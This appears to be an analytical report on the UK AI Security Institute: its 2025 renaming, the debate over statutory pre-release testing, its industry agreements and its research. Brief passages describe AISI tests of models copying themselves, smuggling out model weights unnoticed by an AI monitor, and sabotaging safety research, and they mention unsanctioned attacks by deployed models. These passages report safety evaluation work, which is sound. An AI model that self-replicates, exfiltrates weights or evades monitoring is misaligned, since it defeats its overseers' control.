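The King's Speech of July 2024 repeated Labour's manifesto promise of binding regulation, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. In March 2025, a month after the institute's change of name, ministers still said they wanted to legislate for the most powerful systems. By the summer their emphasis had changed. When an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that approach, a medical regulator deals with medical AI and a financial regulator with AI in banking. It offers little help with a general-purpose model before release, when nobody has yet put it to a particular use.

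The more comprehensive AI bill that ministers were then planning has not appeared. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it by October.

Narayan has kept open the option of a testing law without committing to one. At the Politico Pub, an event at Labour's conference in September 2026, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*. He argued that Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different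 from a ban. Narayan's argument is also irrelevant to testing, because Britain mostly uses models built elsewhere.

Narayan sounded more open to legislation in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone". In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported his warning that a British law could restrict the country's access to overseas technology.

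### Arguments over legal powers

Supporters of a law argue that AISI can do nothing when voluntary cooperation fails. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to obtain models, require companies to report incidents or halt a deployment. Even a company that cooperates with AISI may disagree with it about whether a model is safe, and at present the company decides. The committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts.

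The campaign group ControlAI wants to make AISI an independent regulator that sets and enforces safety standards. This would give its findings legal force, but it might also make companies more guarded with its researchers. Companies now reveal weaknesses in their products to AISI partly because it cannot punish them.

Narayan bases his case against compulsion on results. He told MPs in July that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States used a statute to obtain unreleased models, and Britain was the only such country to obtain them from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He attributed Britain's access to AISI's expertise. His evidence shows that Britain has not needed a law so far, but it does not show that a law would end the companies' cooperation. He also called Britain's ability to get models "very tenuous", which is a reason both to be careful about changing the system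 and to avoid depending on it.

Reynolds's warning depends on whether developers would withhold their products. The European Union already lets its AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers, and the leading American companies have not abandoned that market. But Britain is a smaller market, and a duty to hand over models before release would be more demanding. The United States government could also block access, whatever Parliament decided and however good Britain's relations with the companies were. Byrne said in July that Washington had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models, and Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reported similar concerns that week.

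Even an effective law would not reach every model. Narayan pointed out that Britain cannot stop Chinese developers from releasing capable models for anyone to download. AISI estimated in 2026 that recent open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. A power to delay a dangerous release might therefore gain only months, although that time could be valuable to people repairing vulnerable systems. Parliament would also have to define what companies must submit. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether to test a model alone or an agent with the tools, passwords and network access it will have in use.

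Parliament could also pass a narrower law that requires developers to give AISI notice of a major release, a minimum period for testing and prompt reports of incidents, but leaves the decision to release with them. This would deal with Maynard's complaint about compressed testing and give companies less reason to avoid Britain than a power to block their products would. It would not satisfy the committee, which also wants the state to be able to stop a dangerous model.

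## The renaming of February 2025

The government renamed AISI at the end of the week in which Britain and the United States refused to sign an international declaration on AI. Several journalists read the new name as a further step towards alignment with the United States. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said AISI's work would not change. AISI's research since then is a fairly good test of both claims.

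### From Paris to Munich

The week began with the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park summit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, spoke there on 11 February. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. But he added that not all safety concerns would "go out the window".

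The same day, Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which called for an open, inclusive and ethical approach to AI. Sixty countries signed, including France, China and India, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and a fuller treatment of national security. A Downing Street spokesperson said, "This isn't about the US". Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

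Axios (2025) reported on 13 February that the government was about to replace "safety" with "security" in AISI's name. It quoted Kyle calling AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". Kyle confirmed the change the next day at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy.

### What the government changed

Along with the new name, the government announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and the creation of child sexual abuse images. AISI would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. The government added in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

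The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, describes a test from its work on criminal misuse. Researchers took a set of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded each one many times, put the versions to a range of models and used another model to grade how much help each answer gave. The test used only single written questions, and it measured how willing a model was to help, not whether the help would make someone a more capable criminal.

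In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also said he had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". AISI's remit had already included open models since 2023. Kyle said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. But in July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

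Ministers described the change on bias in several ways. The press release described future work, and it reads as a narrowing of the remit. In Munich, Kyle used the present tense, saying that AISI's scientists "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, he said their work "doesn't centre on" such questions and that the new name better reflected the priorities they had "always focussed on". The two later statements are consistent with his promise that the work would not change. But even if AISI was doing little on bias at the time, the announcement removed a subject that the previous government had included in the remit.

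Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the government had not replied when *Fortune* asked who would now monitor bias. Kyle (2025) gave an answer on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He wrote that his department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on responsible adoption of AI. Neither programme, as he described it, would test a frontier model for bias before release.

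### The Anthropic memorandum

The government also published an agreement with Anthropic that Kyle and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the day before the Munich speech. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), they undertook to explore how AI could help people find government information and use public services online. They listed further areas for possible cooperation:

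- scientific research
- the supply chain for advanced AI
- support for start-ups and universities
- use of Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on data about how people use its models to track the spread of AI through the economy.

The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves the government free to buy from other companies. The two sides announced no financial terms.

The government's new Sovereign AI unit, not AISI, was responsible for the partnership. But in the memorandum, DSIT and Anthropic also agreed to continue researching the capabilities and security risks of AI through the company's existing partnership with AISI. Anthropic was therefore both a potential supplier to the government and a company whose products the government tested. The agreement gave ministers an interest in the success of a company that AISI might have to criticise, though this does not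 show that it influenced any test.

Anthropic has since announced that DSIT chose it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work or training. The government had said in February that it would seek agreements with other leading companies, and it published a similar *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) that July.

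### Explanations for the new name

Kyle called the change "the logical next step" in Britain's approach to responsible AI. He argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, so work on security would help the economy grow. He also said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, but offered no evidence of public opinion.

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start", and its early publications mostly support him. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, AI agents and the strength of safeguards, but not bias. Bhatti (2025) criticised the renaming in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF. Even so, she also thought that AISI had always concentrated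 on extreme risks.

Hogarth was right that most of AISI's effort went into security, but its remit was always wider. Sunak's government launched the institute to examine risks that included bias and misinformation, and Meyer pointed out that it had invited grant applications on AI's effects on society.

Most press coverage linked the renaming to US policy. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) reported that Britain was reshaping its strategy "to better align with the US". Meyer wrote that the revised mission appeared to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump.

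The timing is weak evidence for this. Kyle spoke three days after Vance, but an agreement with Anthropic and a new AISI team working with the Home Office probably took longer than that to arrange. Ministers could tell what the new administration thought before the speech, though, because Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January.

The reference to freedom of speech is more revealing. The founding paper did not list it among the four areas for AISI's tests, so there was no obvious need to rule it out. But Vance had just made censorship and ideological bias one of his four main points in Paris. The denial was probably meant to reassure people who suspected that "AI safety" was a cover for policing opinion, of whom the Trump administration was the most powerful.

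Anonymous Labour sources told the *Guardian* that the government was delaying its AI bill to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. The sources were not talking about AISI's name.

Other evidence counts against the idea that Britain simply followed the United States. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, the two countries refused to sign the Paris declaration "for very different reasons". The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. The British complaint was about national security, which is consistent with the speech Kyle gave three days later. Britain also renamed its institute first. The American institute kept "safety" in its name until June 2025, although a bill in Congress had already proposed dropping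 the word.

A desire to stay on good terms with Washington probably influenced how Kyle presented the change, particularly what he said about bias and free speech, but no public document or named official has confirmed that it was the reason for the new name. The motive would be understandable, because most of the models AISI wants to test come from American companies. In a later technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments promised to advance the partnership between their institutes and exchange staff.

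In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, described the events of 2025 as a "sharp turn" towards American priorities. She reported that Britain and the United States had proposed a new name for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which other members rejected. By February 2026 the network had nevertheless become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But she also noted that Britain helped lead the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while the United States took no part.

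### Defence and independence

*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025) objected to the new defence ties. Heidy Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that is often critical of the technology industry. She thought the partnership with the defence laboratory signalled that the government was turning its attention to how the armed forces and security services could use frontier AI. She argued that such models can be hacked and that an adversary might extract sensitive data used to train them. She feared that superficial checks would give the models a "clean chit" before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators who could not be influenced by partnerships with industry.

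Kyle had described the laboratory's role more narrowly, as helping to assess whether models have scientific abilities that someone could misuse. Assessing this is different from approving a model for military use, and AISI does not certify models as safe for any purpose. Beaumont's arrival from GCHQ in autumn 2025 is not evidence that AISI lowered its standards for defence systems.

Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to answer, because the government announced the Anthropic agreement on the same day. The agreements have not stopped AISI from publishing findings embarrassing to both Anthropic and OpenAI, including reports on unsanctioned attacks by their models. But AISI does not publish all its results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has withheld or softened other findings.

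### The name and the institute's relevance

Bhatti complained that the renaming achieved little. She argued that countries such as China, France and the United States now cared more about adopting AI than about its risks, and that AISI was becoming less relevant under either name. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would collect and spread good practice in using AI.

Her prediction about relevance now looks wrong. By 2026 AISI had early access to models that almost no one else outside the United States could test, and MPs were arguing about whether to give it more power. An institute that promoted good uses of AI might have helped British businesses, but other parts of government could do that, and few could test an unreleased model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks.

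Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less concerned about the name. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes him as saying, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." He argued that safety and security depend on each other. It is sensible to judge the change by whether the work continues, but a name can also affect the work, for example by influencing who applies for jobs and which projects staff feel able to propose.

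### Loss of control after the renaming

A more serious objection was that AISI would now ignore accidents. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that "safety" covers harm in general, whereas "security" usually implies an attacker. It noted that all the examples in the announcement, from biological weapons to fraud, had a clear perpetrator, and compared this approach to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the plane is safe. An AI system might fail in an electricity grid or a financial market without anyone intending harm. Meyer similarly wrote that AISI no longer appeared to focus on the potential for AI "running amok".

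The press release gave them grounds for concern because all its examples were of deliberate misuse, but Kyle's speech did not. He told the Munich audience that AISI wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". He repeated in his letter to Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves".

AISI's later work supports this. In May 2025 it included autonomous systems among its six main areas of risk. It had just built a set of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet without human help. One task required a model to smuggle out the data that make up an AI model while doing a legitimate job, without another AI system noticing. According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, AISI announced grants for 60 projects in February 2026 through the Alignment Project, a research programme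 with £27 million from AISI and its partners. That spring it also published work on whether models would sabotage safety research and whether AI systems would become harder to oversee.

AISI has also taken up the more ordinary accidents. In *Navigating the uncharted* (July 2025), its societal resilience team named excessive reliance on AI in energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications as a priority, along with instability in financial markets. These are close to the examples that the Center for AI Policy feared AISI would neglect. But so far AISI has published much more about loss of control than about infrastructure failures.

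### Persuasion, emotional dependence and bias

Critics in Britain worried more about harm to society. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical considerations.

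Meyer went further and wrote, wrongly, that AISI was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks". The best evidence against this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). AISI employed several of the researchers, including Chris Summerfield, whom it had hired to lead its work on societal impacts. One of the models they tested dates from 27 March 2025, so part of the research took place after the renaming. *Science* published the study that December.

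The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. In the main groups, the model tried to move participants towards a chosen position on one of 707 issues. The researchers compared these participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

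A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by about three percentage points more than a 200-word text by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's initial effect remained a month later. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

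Larger models were more persuasive, but additional training could matter more than size. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The team also trained a system to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a person most. When this system chose the replies of a small, freely available model, the model's effect rose from about six points to nine, about the same as one version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore persuade people without a frontier model, so testing frontier models before release could not fully prevent this kind of manipulation.

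Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The main uncertainty is how far the results apply outside an experiment. Participants were paid and spent an average of nine minutes talking to a chatbot about politics, which voters may be less willing to do.

Persuasion fits fairly easily under security, because a hostile state or a dishonest campaign could use it deliberately. Emotional dependence on chatbots is a less obvious fit, but AISI's societal resilience team made it another of its priorities in July 2025. The team warned that AI companions could leave people, especially the young, open to manipulation and unhealthy attachment. AISI has since studied how the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the user, and whether AI systems disclose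 that they are AI when asked. Both subjects belong with the psychological effects and manipulation that the government included in AISI's original remit.

AISI listed societal resilience and human influence among its six areas of risk, although Rachovitsa thought its new research agenda left "little leeway" for work on them. She was more accurate about AISI's language, finding that it had replaced "societal impacts" with the vaguer "societal resilience" in its public material and had removed references to unequal outcomes.

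That change of language matches a gap in AISI's list of publications, which up to October 2026 contains no title about discrimination or biased outputs. There was none in the year before the renaming either, so the new name did not end an established series of studies. But in 2023 the government planned to test for both, and AISI now has no public plan to do so.
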